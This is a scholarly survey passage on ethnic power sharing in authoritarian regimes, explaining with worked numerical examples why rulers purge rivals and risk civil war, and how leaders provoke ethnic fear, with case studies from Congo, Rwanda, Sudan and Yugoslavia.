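Proportional cabinets should make a change of ruler less frightening. Suppose a country has two equal groups, with q and F as before. The ruler's group gets 57.2 percent of the posts and the other group 42.8 percent, so a group that loses power loses a quarter of its posts. In the earlier example with equal taxes, a group that lost power lost all its patronage, and the ruler could take 1.29 from each supporter. If the group lost only a quarter of the same patronage, he could take about 0.32.

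This calculation assumes that ordinary people benefit from patronage in proportion to their group's posts, but they may not. At the end of Mobutu's rule, ministers earned 40 to 60 times as much as doctors and judges, according to a United Nations estimate. In an earlier version of their paper, Francois, Rainer and Trebbi (2012) warn that fair shares for elites don't guarantee significant benefits for anyone else. They suggest that struggles between elites and ordinary people within each group may cause more of the economic damage usually blamed on ethnic division than researchers had assumed.

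The supplement includes a model of how elites and their followers divide the gains. Followers support a minister from their group because they expect to get more out of a ministry that he runs. Let V be the money a post brings in, and U the value to followers of the services they get when a coethnic holds it. If an outsider holds it, they get only a fraction φ of those services. When the two sides bargain on equal terms, the minister keeps this share of the money:

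1/2 + (1 − φ)U / 2V

If followers are treated equally well whoever runs the ministry, φ is 1 and the minister keeps half. If an outsider would give them nothing and U is 60 percent of V, the minister keeps 80 percent, because his followers have more to lose by deserting him and so accept a smaller share.

Fear of replacement can therefore operate in every group that has ministers, not only the president's. Even in a cabinet that is perfectly fair to elites, each minister could exploit his own followers in this way. Francois and colleagues point out that ministers then have a stronger interest in ethnic mistrust than the ruler does, since mistrust increases their share of the money without reducing the number of posts the ruler must normally give them.

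They don't estimate how much ministers keep, but school openings in Benin suggest when followers would be in a weak position. Before 1991, an ethnic group that lost the education ministry also lost new schools, which gave its members a reason to put up with a greedy minister. That reason largely disappeared once the minister's ethnicity stopped affecting where schools opened.

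## Excluding rivals to prevent coups at the risk of civil war

In the cabinet-sharing model, a ruler can keep insiders loyal by giving them enough posts. Yet rulers often remove powerful partners from government, even when those partners could start a civil war. In 1966, Uganda's prime minister, Milton Obote, a northerner, purged southern ministers and army officers. The country suffered repeated rebellions from the 1970s on.

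*The Enemy Within* (Roessler 2011) explains why a ruler might exclude rivals despite the risk of civil war. A post in government rewards an ally for his loyalty, but it can also give him the soldiers, information and access he needs to seize power. The cabinet-sharing model leaves this out because it treats the chance that a coup succeeds as fixed.

### Why allies turn on each other

Roessler's argument concerns sub-Saharan African regimes in which power depends on personal followings more than on offices. It runs as follows:

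1. A ruler takes power with the help of allies who have armed followers of their own. They divide control of the army and security services among themselves.
2. Each of them would promise not to seize the rest. But no court, parliament or party could punish him for breaking the promise, so the others can't rely on it.
3. Each protects himself by putting people he trusts in important posts. These are often members of his own ethnic group.
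4. The others can't tell whether he is defending himself or preparing a coup. They build up their own networks in response, and everyone becomes less safe.
5. A coup can succeed within hours, so whoever moves first has a large advantage.
6. The ruler therefore removes his ally before the ally can remove him. He can't be sure which of the ally's coethnics belong to the ally's network, so he may exclude the whole group.

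All of this can happen because each man thinks the other might want to rule alone, even if neither does and the two groups don't hate each other.

A purged ally may start a rebellion, but rebels usually have to raise an army far from the capital, which gives the ruler time to respond. In *Ethnic Politics and State Power in Africa*, Roessler (2016) calls the choice between sharing power and excluding rivals the coup-civil war trap, because sharing power prevents civil war but makes it easier for rivals to take over the state.

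Exclusion also weakens the government's defenses against rebellion. A weak state often relies on politicians from a region to tell it what is happening there and to keep local people on its side. When the ruler purges those politicians, he loses their help and gives their followers a reason to fight.

### When exclusion pays the ruler

In the simplest form of this choice, the ruler compares two expected losses. An expected loss is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability.

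Let V be the value of holding office. If the ruler includes a rival, he gives up posts and patronage worth s, and the rival overthrows him with probability c. His expected loss is

s + c(V − s)

If he excludes the rival, a rebellion begins with probability r. The rebels win with probability w. If they lose, the ruler still pays k to defeat them. His expected loss is

r[wV + (1 − w)k]

He excludes the rival when the second amount is smaller than the first.

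In an example with invented numbers, holding office is worth 100 to the ruler. If he includes the rival, he gives up 10 in posts and patronage, and the rival has a 20 percent chance of overthrowing him. If he excludes the rival, there is a 50 percent chance of a rebellion, which would succeed one time in five. Defeating the rebellion would reduce the ruler's payoff by 15.

The ruler expects to lose 28 if he includes his rival (10 + 0.2 × 90) and 16 if he excludes him (0.5 × (20 + 12)). He therefore excludes him, even though a civil war is more than twice as likely as a coup would have been.

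Now suppose that everyone else in the country would lose 50 in a coup and 400 in a civil war. Their expected loss is 10 if the ruler shares power and 200 if he excludes the rival. Excluding the rival therefore reduces the ruler's expected loss by 12 but increases everyone else's by 190.

The ruler would prefer to share power with a rival who was certain to remain loyal, since he would lose only 10 by doing so. The rival might well prefer this to fighting a war. However, the ruler would agree only if he thought the chance of a coup was below about 7 percent, and the rival cannot convince him that it is.

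Exclusion may also let the ruler take more from his own supporters. If he purges the rival group, a successor from that group is more likely to purge his supporters in return, so they have more to fear from losing power. This effect would make exclusion more attractive to the ruler, though Roessler's argument doesn't depend on it.

### What happened to purged allies

Roessler tested the argument by combining data on which African ethnic groups held power with original data on the ethnicity of people who plotted coups and rebellions. Excluding a group lowered the risk of a coup and raised the risk of civil war. In *The Dictator's Powersharing Dilemma*, Paine (2019) calculates from Roessler's data that groups with cabinet posts or similar positions were 2.2 times as likely as excluded groups to carry out a successful coup.

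By that figure, excluded groups still carried out successful coups at nearly half the rate of included groups. One likely reason is that a group can lose its ministers and still have officers in the army.

Rulers were significantly more likely to exclude the allies who had helped them take power than to exclude other partners in government. This is strong evidence for Roessler's explanation. Those allies are dangerous because they have already helped to overthrow one government. If rulers excluded groups out of dislike, or to keep more patronage for their own people, they would have no obvious reason to single them out.

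In the first three years after a purge, these former allies and their coethnics were 16 times as likely to rebel as when they shared power at the top of the regime. Part of that increase may reflect whom rulers chose to purge, since a ruler is most likely to turn on an ally who is already preparing to fight and might have rebelled anyway.

The trade-off also seems to extend beyond ethnic exclusion. *Trading coups for civil war* (Powell 2014) presents evidence that efforts to prevent coups generally make civil war more likely.

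### Which groups rebel

Much of this research relies on the Ethnic Power Relations data, which Cederman, Wimmer and Min (2010) introduced in *Why Do Ethnic Groups Rebel?* The original version covers 155 countries from 1946 to 2005. Nearly a hundred experts helped judge how much power each group's leaders had over the presidency, the cabinet, the senior civil service and the army.

The data include a group only if a political organization claims to represent it in national politics or the state deliberately excludes its members from power. The classification depends on whether a group's representatives have meaningful influence, not on how many ministers it has, so a group with a token minister can count as excluded.

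Cederman and colleagues linked each group to the armed conflicts that rebels fought in its name, counting any conflict that killed at least 25 people in battle in a year. The table shows how often such conflicts began. A group-year is one group observed for one year.

| Position of the group's leaders | Group-years | Conflicts begun | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule alone, or with token partners | 3,381 | None, by definition | None |
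| Senior partner in government | 2,884 | 9 | 0.31% |
| Junior partner in government | 5,357 | 18 | 0.34% |
| Excluded, with regional autonomy | 5,433 | 13 | 0.24% |
| Excluded and powerless | 7,482 | 45 | 0.60% |
| Excluded through active discrimination | 4,506 | 42 | 0.93% |
| Control a region they have declared independent | 476 | 19 | 3.99% |

Overall, the yearly rate of rebellion was 0.66 percent for excluded groups and 0.23 percent for included ones. This comparison exaggerates the difference because some included groups ruled alone or nearly alone and could not rebel against themselves. Without them, the rate for included groups is 0.33 percent, so excluded groups rebelled about twice as often. After adjusting for national income, population, group size and past conflict, Cederman and colleagues put the ratio at about three.

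Even so, excluded groups rarely rebelled. At a rate of 0.66 percent a year, an excluded group would rebel about once in 150 years, so a ruler who excludes a single group will usually not face a rebellion from it. The risk is greater when he excludes many groups or a large one, since larger excluded groups were more likely to rebel.

The risk of rebellion is also greater when a group has just lost power. A group whose position had worsened in the previous two years was about five times as likely to rebel as an included group. Cederman and colleagues attribute this to anger at losing status, while Roessler emphasizes a struggle between leaders with armed followers. The two explanations are compatible, because a purged commander needs angry people to recruit.

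If a partner in government has a 0.33 percent chance of rebelling in a given year, Roessler's 16-fold increase would raise it to about 5 percent. A ruler who thinks a coup is likely may still accept that serious risk.

Governments choose whom to exclude, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference exclusion causes. *Executive Power Sharing in the Face of Civil War* examines how the threat a group poses affects a government's willingness to share power with it. The figures understate the effect of exclusion if governments bring the most dangerous groups into power to pacify them, and overstate it if governments keep those groups out.

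### The break between Kabila and his allies

Roessler's main test case is the coalition that overthrew Mobutu. In 1996 Rwanda's Tutsi-led government backed a rebellion in eastern Zaire, partly to break up refugee camps that Hutu forces responsible for the 1994 genocide were using as bases. Congolese Tutsi supplied many of the first fighters. Laurent Kabila, a veteran rebel from the southern province of Katanga, became their leader although he had few soldiers of his own. The rebels took the capital, Kinshasa, after about seven months, and Kabila became president in May 1997.

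Kabila now depended on soldiers who were loyal to someone else. A Rwandan officer, James Kabarebe, was chief of staff of the Congolese army, and Congolese Tutsi held senior posts, including foreign minister. Many Congolese regarded these men as foreign occupiers, so Kabila also lost popular support by keeping them.

Laurent Kabila brought more Katangans into the army and security services as a counterweight. This protected him against a coup but also made it easier for him to get rid of his allies. By mid-1998 each side had reason to fear that the other would strike first.

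In July 1998 Kabila dismissed Kabarebe as chief of staff, and at the end of the month he ordered Rwandan troops out of the country. On August 2, army units in the east mutinied with Rwanda's support. Within days Kabarebe flew soldiers across the country to Kitona, a military base near the Atlantic coast, and advanced on Kinshasa from the west. His forces captured the Inga dam and cut off the capital's electricity. Troops from Angola and Zimbabwe saved Kabila's government.

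The war continued until 2003, drew in several neighboring countries, and killed far more people through hunger and disease than through fighting. In the war's first weeks, soldiers and civilians in Kinshasa hunted down and killed Tutsi.

The sequence closely follows Roessler's argument. Two allies shared an army, neither could trust the other, and war followed when one expelled the other. But Kabila's most important allies served a foreign government with its own reasons to fight. Hutu militias were still attacking Rwanda from Congolese territory, and eastern Congo had valuable minerals. Rwanda might have intervened again even if Kabila had kept Kabarebe.

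Exclusion also protected Kabila less than we would expect from the theory. The rebels almost reached the capital within a month, and he survived only because other countries sent troops. In January 2001, one of his bodyguards shot and killed him.

The war in Darfur, in western Sudan, developed more slowly. Omar al-Bashir took power in 1989 with the help of an Islamist movement led by Hassan al-Turabi, which had members across the country. When a rebellion began in Darfur in the early 1990s, the movement's local members helped the government defeat it. Bashir came to fear that Turabi would take over, and removed him from power in 1999. The split cost the government many of its Darfuri supporters, some of whom joined the rebellion that broke out in 2003. Without these supporters' networks, the government relied heavily on militias that attacked civilians from the rebels' ethnic groups.

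Kabila's former allies had an army ready when he expelled them, so war followed within days. Turabi's supporters in Darfur had no army ready, and the purge was damaging there mainly because the government lost people who could have prevented a rebellion.

### When sharing holds

In *Self-Enforcing Power Sharing in Weak States*, Roessler and Ohls (2018) argue that power sharing can last without strong institutions or outside peacekeepers if both groups could retake the capital after losing power. Excluding such a strong rival is too dangerous for the ruler, and a coup is less attractive to the rival because it would have to fight the ruler's group afterward. They measure a group's strength by its size and how close it lives to the capital.

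The earlier example shows why both conditions matter. Suppose the rival group is large and lives near the capital. If the ruler excludes it, the chance of rebellion is now 80 percent, and half of rebellions succeed. His expected loss from exclusion rises from 16 to 46, so he shares power as long as the risk of a coup remains at 20 percent.

| Rival group | Chance of a coup if included | Ruler's loss from inclusion | Ruler's loss from exclusion | Choice |
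|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak and far from the capital | 20% | 28 | 16 | Exclude |
| Strong, but the ruler's group could fight back | 20% | 28 | 46 | Share |
| Strong, and the ruler's group could not | 50% | 55 | 46 | Exclude |

In the last row, excluding the strong rival is very dangerous, but sharing power with it is worse. In Paine's formal model, a large group that could win a rebellion may also be better at carrying out a coup, so a stronger rival makes the ruler more willing to share power only if the rival's strength helps it much more in a rebellion than in a coup.

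*The Dictator's Power‐Sharing Dilemma* (Paine 2020), a summary of the published article, gives Angola as an example. The faction that took control at independence in 1975 knew that excluding its rivals would almost certainly mean continued rebellion. It excluded them anyway because a coup was the more immediate danger, and the civil war lasted for decades.

A government can also choose to share power with a rival group when that group is small but already has many of the army's officers. Nigeria's first government after independence did this, even though it regarded the group's leaders as rivals, because a purge could have provoked a coup or rebellion.

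#### A threat from outside both groups

So far the ruler and his rival have had only each other to fear. Paine adds an outside force that might overthrow them both, such as a communist insurgency or a mass uprising. Whether this threat keeps them allied depends on how the rival would fare if the outsiders took power.

A rival in government accepts his share of state revenue, S, if

(1 − νθ)S ≥ p[1 − θ(1 − κ)](1 − φ)

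The left side is what he can expect if he stays loyal. If he and the ruler fight each other, the outsiders take over with probability θ. If they stand together, that probability falls to νθ.

The right side is his expected payoff from a coup, which succeeds with probability p and destroys a fraction φ of the revenue. The parameter κ measures how well he would do under the outsiders, from 0 if he would get nothing to 1 if he would do as well as after a successful coup that left him in charge.

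Suppose, for illustration, that p is 0.5 and φ is 0.2. With no outside threat, the ruler must give the rival 40 percent of the revenue to keep him loyal. Now suppose that outsiders would take over with probability 0.6 if the two men fought, and that ν is 0.2. If the rival would get nothing under the outsiders, he stays loyal for only 18 percent. If he would do as well under them as after winning a coup, he demands 45 percent, and a ruler who can't pay that much may exclude him.

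Fear of a successor works here much as it does in Padró i Miquel's model, except that it unites members of the elite who might otherwise fight each other. Paine cites Malaysian business leaders who feared communist rule and white South Africans who feared majority rule. In both countries, the threat from below helped the regime last. In Egypt in 2011, by contrast, the army expected to do reasonably well if Hosni Mubarak fell, and it sided with the protesters.

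#### Sharing the army as well as the cabinet

A ruler can take back a ministry whenever he likes unless its holder has some means of resisting. Meng, Paine and Powell (2023) therefore argue that a ruler truly shares power only if he gives up enough of it that breaking the deal would hurt him. Giving up that much power makes his promises more believable but also makes him easier to overthrow.

Chad shows the danger of sharing power with armed rivals. A 1979 agreement there divided the presidency, vice presidency and defense ministry among the three main sides in a civil war and called for them to merge their armies (Paine 2024, *The Threat-Enhancing Effect of Authoritarian Power Sharing*). Before the armies merged, the defense minister attacked the government with his own troops, and he won in 1982. In Paine's model, a ruler who foresees this may choose to face a revolt while he is strong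 rather than share power and bargain later from a weaker position.

But former comrades don't always turn on each other. In *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability*, Meng and Paine find that regimes founded by rebels are usually very durable. They argue that rebel leaders in a long war have to give their commanders real authority, and that years of cooperation make later promises credible. Kabila and his allies had fought together for only seven months, so they had much less reason to trust each other.

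*Power-Sharing Coalitions and Ethnic Armed Conflict*, which covers 137 countries from 1946 to 2013, argues that leaders form larger coalitions, rather than narrowing their governments, when they are unsure how serious the threats against them are. In its model, satisfying the leaders of violent factions lowers the risk of rebellion, but the risk of a coup remains.

### Purges that provoke coups

The calculation so far assumes that a ruler can exclude his rival before the rival reacts. If the rival's coethnics hold important army commands, an attempted purge may set off the coup it was meant to prevent. Harkness (2016) argues in *The ethnic army and the state* that this has happened repeatedly in Africa, both when rulers tried to fill the army with their own coethnics and when they tried to dismantle an ethnic army built by a predecessor. Earlier cross-country comparisons found little consistent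 connection between ethnicity and coups, but they could easily have missed this pattern, because the danger comes from trying to change an army's ethnic makeup, and a diverse army may be stable if left alone.

In Cameroon, an attempted coup in 1984 followed the transfer of power from Ahidjo to Biya. Cederman and colleagues interpret the coup attempt as a reaction to Ahidjo's group losing power. In Togo, President Gnassingbé Eyadéma had favored his own group, the Kabré, in the army. He had to accept a power-sharing government in 1991, and his supporters in the army launched a coup later that year. A ruler who wants to bring rivals into government may therefore also have to worry about a coup by his own soldiers.

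We can add the risk of a failed purge to the first worked example. If an attempt to exclude the rival has a probability z of provoking a successful coup, the ruler's expected loss from trying is 100z + 16(1 − z). If z is 10 percent, he should still try, because his expected loss is 24.4, compared with 28 from sharing power. If z is above about 14 percent, he does better to leave the rival in place.

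Rulers who survive this dangerous period may be safer afterward. According to the University of St Andrews' *Ethnic stacking keeps dictators in power*, Harkness's later data show that 32.1 percent of African leaders filled their security forces with members of favored ethnic groups, and that the practice helps dictators stay in office. Some of this apparent benefit may be survivorship bias, because rulers who fell while attempting a purge never completed one.

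A completed purge also gives the remaining soldiers a strong reason to fear a change of ruler. An officer who owes his job to his ethnicity can expect to lose it under a leader from another group. If he has helped repress that group, he may also expect reprisals like those the Krahn feared in Liberia.

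## How leaders provoke conflict that makes a rival group look dangerous

Supporters often have to guess whether a rival group wants a share of power or intends to attack, although Padró i Miquel's model assumes they know exactly how a ruler from that group would treat them. A leader can exploit this uncertainty by provoking violence that makes the rival group look dangerous. He can then take more from his supporters because they fear that group more.

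The political scientists Rui de Figueiredo and Barry Weingast developed this argument in a 1999 chapter, *The Rationality of Fear*. As Kaufman (2006) summarizes it in *Symbolic Politics or Rational Choice*, they argue that ordinary people prefer peace, but that a leader who expects to lose power may prefer conflict. People see the violence but don't know whether their own leader provoked it or the other side started it. They reasonably conclude that the other group may be dangerous and turn to the leader who promises protection.

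### Why an insecure leader takes the risk

War can ruin a leader, so he needs a strong reason to risk it. Suppose that holding office is worth 100 to him in peacetime, 70 after a war has damaged the country, and that losing office is worth nothing. If he has a 20 percent chance of keeping office in peacetime, the expected value of peace to him is 20. If provoking a conflict would raise that chance to 40 percent, the expected value of conflict is 28, so he provokes one. A leader with an 80 percent chance of keeping office in peacetime would not provoke a conflict even if it guaranteed his job, because his expected value would fall from 80 to 70.

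De Figueiredo and Weingast apply the argument to Slobodan Milošević, who led Serbia as Yugoslavia broke up. Fearon and Laitin (2000), in *Violence and the Social Construction of Ethnic Identity*, recount that in 1987 he turned against his political patron and made protecting Serbs in the province of Kosovo a central issue. Wintrobe (2002), in *Slobodan Milosevic and the Fire of Nationalism*, likewise interprets Milošević's provocations as an attempt to stay in office after the old basis of power had collapsed.

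Croatia responded by adopting a national symbol associated with the fascist Ustasha regime and discriminating against its Serb minority. *Cycles of Conflict* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2014) reports that many accounts attribute these actions partly to Croats' fear of Milošević. But Serbs who were unsure who had caused the tension could take them as evidence that Milošević was right and Croats meant them harm.

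De Figueiredo and Weingast conclude that the conflict was not inevitable, according to Wikisum's *De Figueiredo and Weingast*, student notes that quote the chapter. They argue that no leader would have wanted to exploit ethnic fear if Milošević had been sure of his political future or if his reformist opponents had been in power.

### How one violent incident can change a group's mind

An example with invented numbers shows why followers might react this way. Suppose members of a group think there is a 10 percent chance that the rival group is aggressive. Violence breaks out with probability 0.9 if the rival is aggressive and 0.3 if it isn't, because accidents, criminals or provocation by the members' own leader can also cause it.

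In 1,000 such situations, 100 would involve an aggressive rival, and 90 of those would turn violent. The other 900 would involve a peaceful rival, and 270 of those would turn violent. Only 90 of the 360 violent cases would involve an aggressive rival, so the chance that the rival is aggressive is 25 percent once violence has occurred.

Suppose the group loses 10 by arming and 60 if an aggressive rival catches it unprepared. The group should arm if the chance of facing such a rival is above one in six. Before the violence, its expected loss from staying unarmed is 6, so it doesn't arm. Afterward the expected loss is 15, so it does. Arming is then sensible even though the rival is peaceful in three out of four such cases.

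If being caught unprepared would mean a loss of 600, the group arms even when the chance is only 2 percent. De Figueiredo and Weingast likewise conclude that people who fear something terrible enough will support a nationalist leader even if they think it is unlikely.

Followers can protect themselves to some extent by distrusting their leader. If they think he provokes trouble so often that violence would break out more than half the time even with a peaceful rival, an outbreak no longer persuades them to arm. They can also learn from the absence of violence. Only 10 of the 640 situations without violence involve an aggressive rival, so the chance that the rival is aggressive falls below 2 percent. A leader who provokes violence deprives his followers of that reassurance.

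Rwanda in early 1993 closely fits the argument. Extremists from the Hutu majority, led by relatives of the president's wife, feared losing power under a peace agreement. The agreement would have brought moderate Hutus into government with the Rwandan Patriotic Front (RPF), a rebel army mostly of exiles from the Tutsi minority. After the two sides signed a power-sharing deal that January, the extremists' death squads killed 300 Tutsi in six days. The RPF broke the cease-fire and advanced toward the capital, and its soldiers also committed atrocities. Fearon and Laitin write that Hutu moderates, unable to tell who was to blame for the cease-fire's failure, trusted the RPF less. The Hutu opposition split, as the extremists had hoped.

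### How fear confirms itself

When one group arms, the other has to judge whether it is aggressive or just frightened. Suppose the rival also starts out thinking there is a 10 percent chance that the first group is aggressive. It expects an aggressive group to arm for certain, and a peaceful group to arm out of fear 40 percent of the time. When it sees the first group arm, it raises its estimate of the chance that the group is aggressive to 22 percent. If it faces the same consequences as the first group, it arms too.

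The first group sees this, reasons the same way, and raises its own estimate from 25 to 45 percent. Each group now fears the other more, even though both may have armed only to defend themselves.

The spiral depends on each group underestimating how much it frightens the other. If the first group understood that even a peaceful rival would arm in response, seeing the rival arm would leave its estimate at 25 percent.

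Hard times can start the same process without any provocation. In the model in *Mutual fear and civil war*, people who mobilize give up their peacetime earnings, so mobilizing costs less when work is scarce. If a recession halved the cost of arming in the example, the group would arm once the chance of an aggressive rival exceeded 8 percent, so its original estimate of 10 percent would be enough.

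### Why spirals of distrust can end

Most ethnic conflicts end, which would not happen if hostility always made groups more afraid. Acemoglu and Wolitzky explain this with a model in which two groups take turns acting toward each other. Either group may be aggressive, in which case it is always hostile. Otherwise it prefers peace but responds to hostility with hostility.

Each generation sees only the other group's latest action and doesn't know how the conflict began. Sometimes it mistakes a peaceful act for a hostile one. One such mistake can start a conflict between two peaceful groups, because each then reacts to the other's hostility.

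Let b be the initial chance that the other group is truly aggressive, and m the chance that a peaceful act looks hostile. A generation that sees hostility in period t, while the spiral could still be running, puts the chance that the other group is aggressive at

b / [b + (1 − b)(1 − (1 − m)^t)]

The term 1 − (1 − m)^t is the chance that at least one mistake has happened by period t. This chance grows over time, so hostility becomes weaker evidence of aggression. If b and m are both 10 percent, the estimate is 53 percent in the first period, 24 percent in the fourth and 16 percent in the eighth.

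Suppose mutual peace is worth 4 to each group and mutual hostility 3, while a group that acts peacefully and meets hostility gets nothing. Neither group gains by attacking a peaceful neighbor. With these payoffs, a group risks acting peacefully once its estimate falls below one in six, which happens in the eighth period. If the other group is peaceful too, cooperation resumes until the next mistake.

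Acemoglu and Wolitzky note that m can also represent provocateurs who benefit from conflict. More provocation makes hostility less informative, but it also makes a peaceful gesture more likely to fail. In this example, raising m from 10 to 15 percent lengthens the wait for a peaceful gesture from eight periods to twelve. If m is above about 17 percent, the groups never cooperate.

The model helps explain how even hard-liners can make peace. Colombia's Liberals and Conservatives had fought repeatedly since the 1850s, but in 1957 they reached a lasting power-sharing agreement. Laureano Gómez, one of the most uncompromising Conservatives, was among the leaders behind it. However, the model leaves out leaders who need the conflict to continue and can keep supplying new reasons for distrust.

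### Stories that voters have no reason to check

A leader can also create fear by spreading stories about another group's crimes. Glaeser (2004) argues in *The Political Economy of Hatred* that politicians do this when their opponents' policies would benefit that group. Voters who think the group is dangerous will reject a candidate who would help it. Repetition can make even false stories effective.

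Voters check these stories only if knowing the truth would benefit them personally. Suppose checking costs 5. A shopkeeper who would lose 20 by needlessly refusing to deal with the group has good reason to check. A voter who never meets the group has almost no reason to, because one vote is unlikely to change an election. Hatred should therefore spread most easily against groups that matter politically but have little contact with the majority.

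Glaeser uses this argument to explain the rise of racial hatred in the American South after the 1880s. The Populist movement proposed redistributing money from rich to poor, which would have helped most Black southerners, and some Populists sought their votes. Opponents responded by spreading racial hatred. Once left-wing southern politicians had accepted anti-Black laws, their rivals had less to gain from spreading hatred, and racial demagoguery declined. This sequence fits the model, but Glaeser's account is one interpretation of the history and doesn't test the model.

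Such stories are especially useful to a ruler who fears a challenger from his own group. He can portray the challenger as a friend of the rival group, so that replacing the ruler seems to hand power to the enemy. Hutu extremists did this when they called moderate Hutus stooges of the Tutsi. In Padró i Miquel's terms, this lowers supporters' estimate of p_oust, their group's chance of keeping power if they oust the ruler, even if the real chance has not changed.

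### What leaders and followers want

Competition within a group often seems to set off violence against outsiders. Fearon and Laitin reviewed six books on ethnic violence to see what leaders and their followers gained from it. In the clearest cases, which were Rwanda, Sudan and Yugoslavia, leaders turned to ethnic conflict during struggles between extremists and moderates in their own group.

In Sudan, President Jaafar al-Nimeiri made peace with southern rebels in 1972 but later faced a growing Islamist movement in the north. In 1983 he imposed Islamic law on the whole country and divided the south into three regions, and the civil war resumed. On this account, Nimeiri feared northern radicals more than he feared the south.

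It is harder to explain why ordinary people accept the harm from the conflict. They may support their leader, even if they know he caused the danger, because once violence begins they need protection and can't easily agree on another leader to provide it.

Many of the fighters may not be following a leader's call. In Bosnia, some men crossed the border from Serbia to fight at weekends and returned to badly paid jobs on Monday. Others joined to loot or settle private disputes. Fearon and Laitin suggest that such men can start a cycle of revenge that gives their more peaceful neighbors a real reason to fear the other group. If so, the leader needs to persuade very few people at the start.

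### Evidence from radio and riots

The best evidence that propaganda can increase ethnic violence comes from Rwanda. The radio station RTLM began broadcasting in July 1993, mixing music and jokes with racist messages, and during the 1994 genocide it called for killing Tutsi. *Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott, 2014) uses village-level data to estimate the station's effect on the number of people prosecuted for genocide violence. The method, described in an early draft (Yanagizawa, 2009), relies on Rwanda's hills, which blocked the signal in some places but not others for reasons arguably unrelated to local politics.

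Yanagizawa-Drott attributes about 51,000 perpetrators, or roughly 10 percent of the violence, to the station. The broadcasts led both militia members and ordinary civilians to take part in more killings. Militia violence also rose in neighboring villages, and this indirect effect was larger than the direct one.

These results are good evidence that the broadcasts led more people to kill, but they don't show that fear was the reason. In *Propaganda and Conflict*, an earlier version of the paper, Yanagizawa-Drott (2012) suggests that radio may also have helped people coordinate, because someone who heard the call to kill could expect others to act on it too. The estimate is also based on where people could receive the station rather than on who listened. Signal coverage is a poor measure of exposure if people in many villages within range had no radio or listened to something else.

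In *Cross-border media and nationalism*, DellaVigna, Enikolopov and colleagues (2011) offer evidence on how one side's nationalism affects the other. They studied Croatian villages after about a decade of peace. Many Croats there listened to Serbian public radio, mostly for its nonpolitical programs. The broadcasts were meant for Serbs in Serbia. In villages that could receive them, extreme nationalist parties won more votes and ethnically offensive graffiti were more common. A later version, *Cross-Border Media and Nationalism* (2012), reports that some voters had switched from a moderate nationalist party.

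A laboratory experiment also found that the broadcasts increased anti-Serbian feeling, which supports the idea that nationalist messages aimed at one group can make another more hostile. But the experiment measured hostility, which may come from anger as much as from fear. The Croatian voters were also reacting to foreign broadcasts rather than to provocation by their own leaders.

In India, politicians can take advantage of violence they didn't start. The political scientist Paul Brass investigated local disputes, including an alleged rape, the alleged theft of a religious idol and alleged police brutality. He often could not establish what had happened or why, but politicians competing for power presented some of these disputes as conflicts between Hindus and Muslims, which made riots more likely. Fearon and Laitin find Brass's account of motives persuasive, but such case studies can't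 show how many votes a riot wins or how often politicians cause one.

### Whether followers are deceived

Kaufman tested the argument against events in Sudan and Rwanda and found little sign that leaders had fooled their followers. Hutu extremists did not hide the massacres of January 1993, yet some Hutu moderates turned against the RPF after it retaliated. RTLM openly announced the genocide as it happened. In Sudan, Kaufman argues, Nimeiri imposed Islamic law because northerners wanted it, but Fearon and Laitin, relying on interviews by the scholar Francis Deng, describe northern opinion as moderate.

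The evidence from Rwanda counts against de Figueiredo and Weingast's claim that followers must be unsure who started the violence. Provocation can work even when everyone knows who is responsible, because followers can learn about the rival group from how it responds. Suppose an aggressive group would retaliate against civilians with a probability of 80 percent, and a more restrained one with a probability of 30 percent. A follower who initially saw a 10 percent chance that the rival group was aggressive would raise his estimate to 23 percent after such retaliation. In the earlier example, that is enough to make him arm, even if he knows that his own leader struck first.

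Kaufman's other main objection is that the genocide was a poor way to stay in power. The RPF had already shown itself to be the stronger force, but the extremists used their best troops to kill civilians instead of fighting it, and the RPF soon drove them out of the country. De Figueiredo and Weingast suggest that the extremists planned to regroup in exile, but Kaufman finds no evidence of this. The objection is convincing because, although a desperate leader might start a war to stay in office, the extremists could have seized power without trying to exterminate the Tutsi.

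Kaufman thinks hostile myths and emotions explain more. Hutu schoolchildren had learned to see the Tutsi as natural enemies, and politicians could draw on that hostility. McDoom also emphasizes emotion in *The psychology of threat in intergroup conflict*, using surveys, interviews and radio broadcasts from Rwanda to argue that threats mobilize people mainly through fear, which drives the two groups' attitudes apart.

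Fearon and Laitin had already objected to explanations based on myths, because myths last for generations but mass violence is occasional. In the 1970s and 1980s, the same Rwandan ideology had justified excluding the Tutsi from politics while allowing them a place in the economy. Kaufman agrees that myths alone are not enough, and that economic decline helps explain when leaders chose violence.

The two accounts are more compatible than this dispute suggests. A hostile myth can raise people's initial estimate of the danger. If that estimate were 20 percent instead of 10 in the earlier example, the group would arm without any provocation. Myths could therefore explain why some groups are easy to frighten, while a leader's insecurity explains why he tries to frighten them when he does.

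People's actions don't reliably show whether a leader has convinced them that a rival group is dangerous. Soldiers and police directed the major massacres in Rwanda and forced many reluctant Hutus to take part. One elderly man said he would have been killed if he had refused, but he also described the killing as defending his people against the Tutsi. It is hard to tell how much he acted from fear of the militias and how much from belief in their propaganda.

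## Why one social division becomes political and another does not

The models described so far assume that everyone knows which groups are rivals. But most people belong to several groups at once, by language, religion, region and clan, and politicians could appeal to them along any of these divisions, which political scientists call cleavages. The cleavage that dominates politics determines whom a ruler's supporters have reason to fear.

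### Neighbors on both sides of a border

The Chewa and Tumbuka peoples live on both sides of the border between Malawi and Zambia. Colonial administrators drew that border without regard to culture, so the differences between Chewas and Tumbukas are the same in both countries. Posner (2004), in *The Political Salience of Cultural Difference*, used the border as a natural experiment. He surveyed people in four villages near it, one Chewa and one Tumbuka village in each country.

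In Malawi, about 60 percent of respondents said they would not vote for a presidential candidate from the other group, and more than half would not marry one of its members. In Zambia, only about 20 percent ruled out voting for such a candidate, and about a quarter ruled out marriage.

Posner attributes the contrast to the size of the groups. Chewas make up about 28 percent of Malawi's population and Tumbukas about 12 percent, so a politician can build a national following on either. In Zambia they make up only about 7 and 4 percent, so neither group is large enough to be a useful political base by itself, and both belong to a larger bloc of people who speak Nyanja.

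The two countries differ in other ways. Hastings Banda, who led Malawi for its first three decades, promoted Chewa culture and made Chewa the national language, which could have angered Tumbukas regardless of how many there were. Group size may also help explain Banda's policy, since a leader gains more by championing a large group than a small one. But a comparison of two countries can't separate the effect of group size from the effect of Banda's choices.

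### Choosing the smaller winning group

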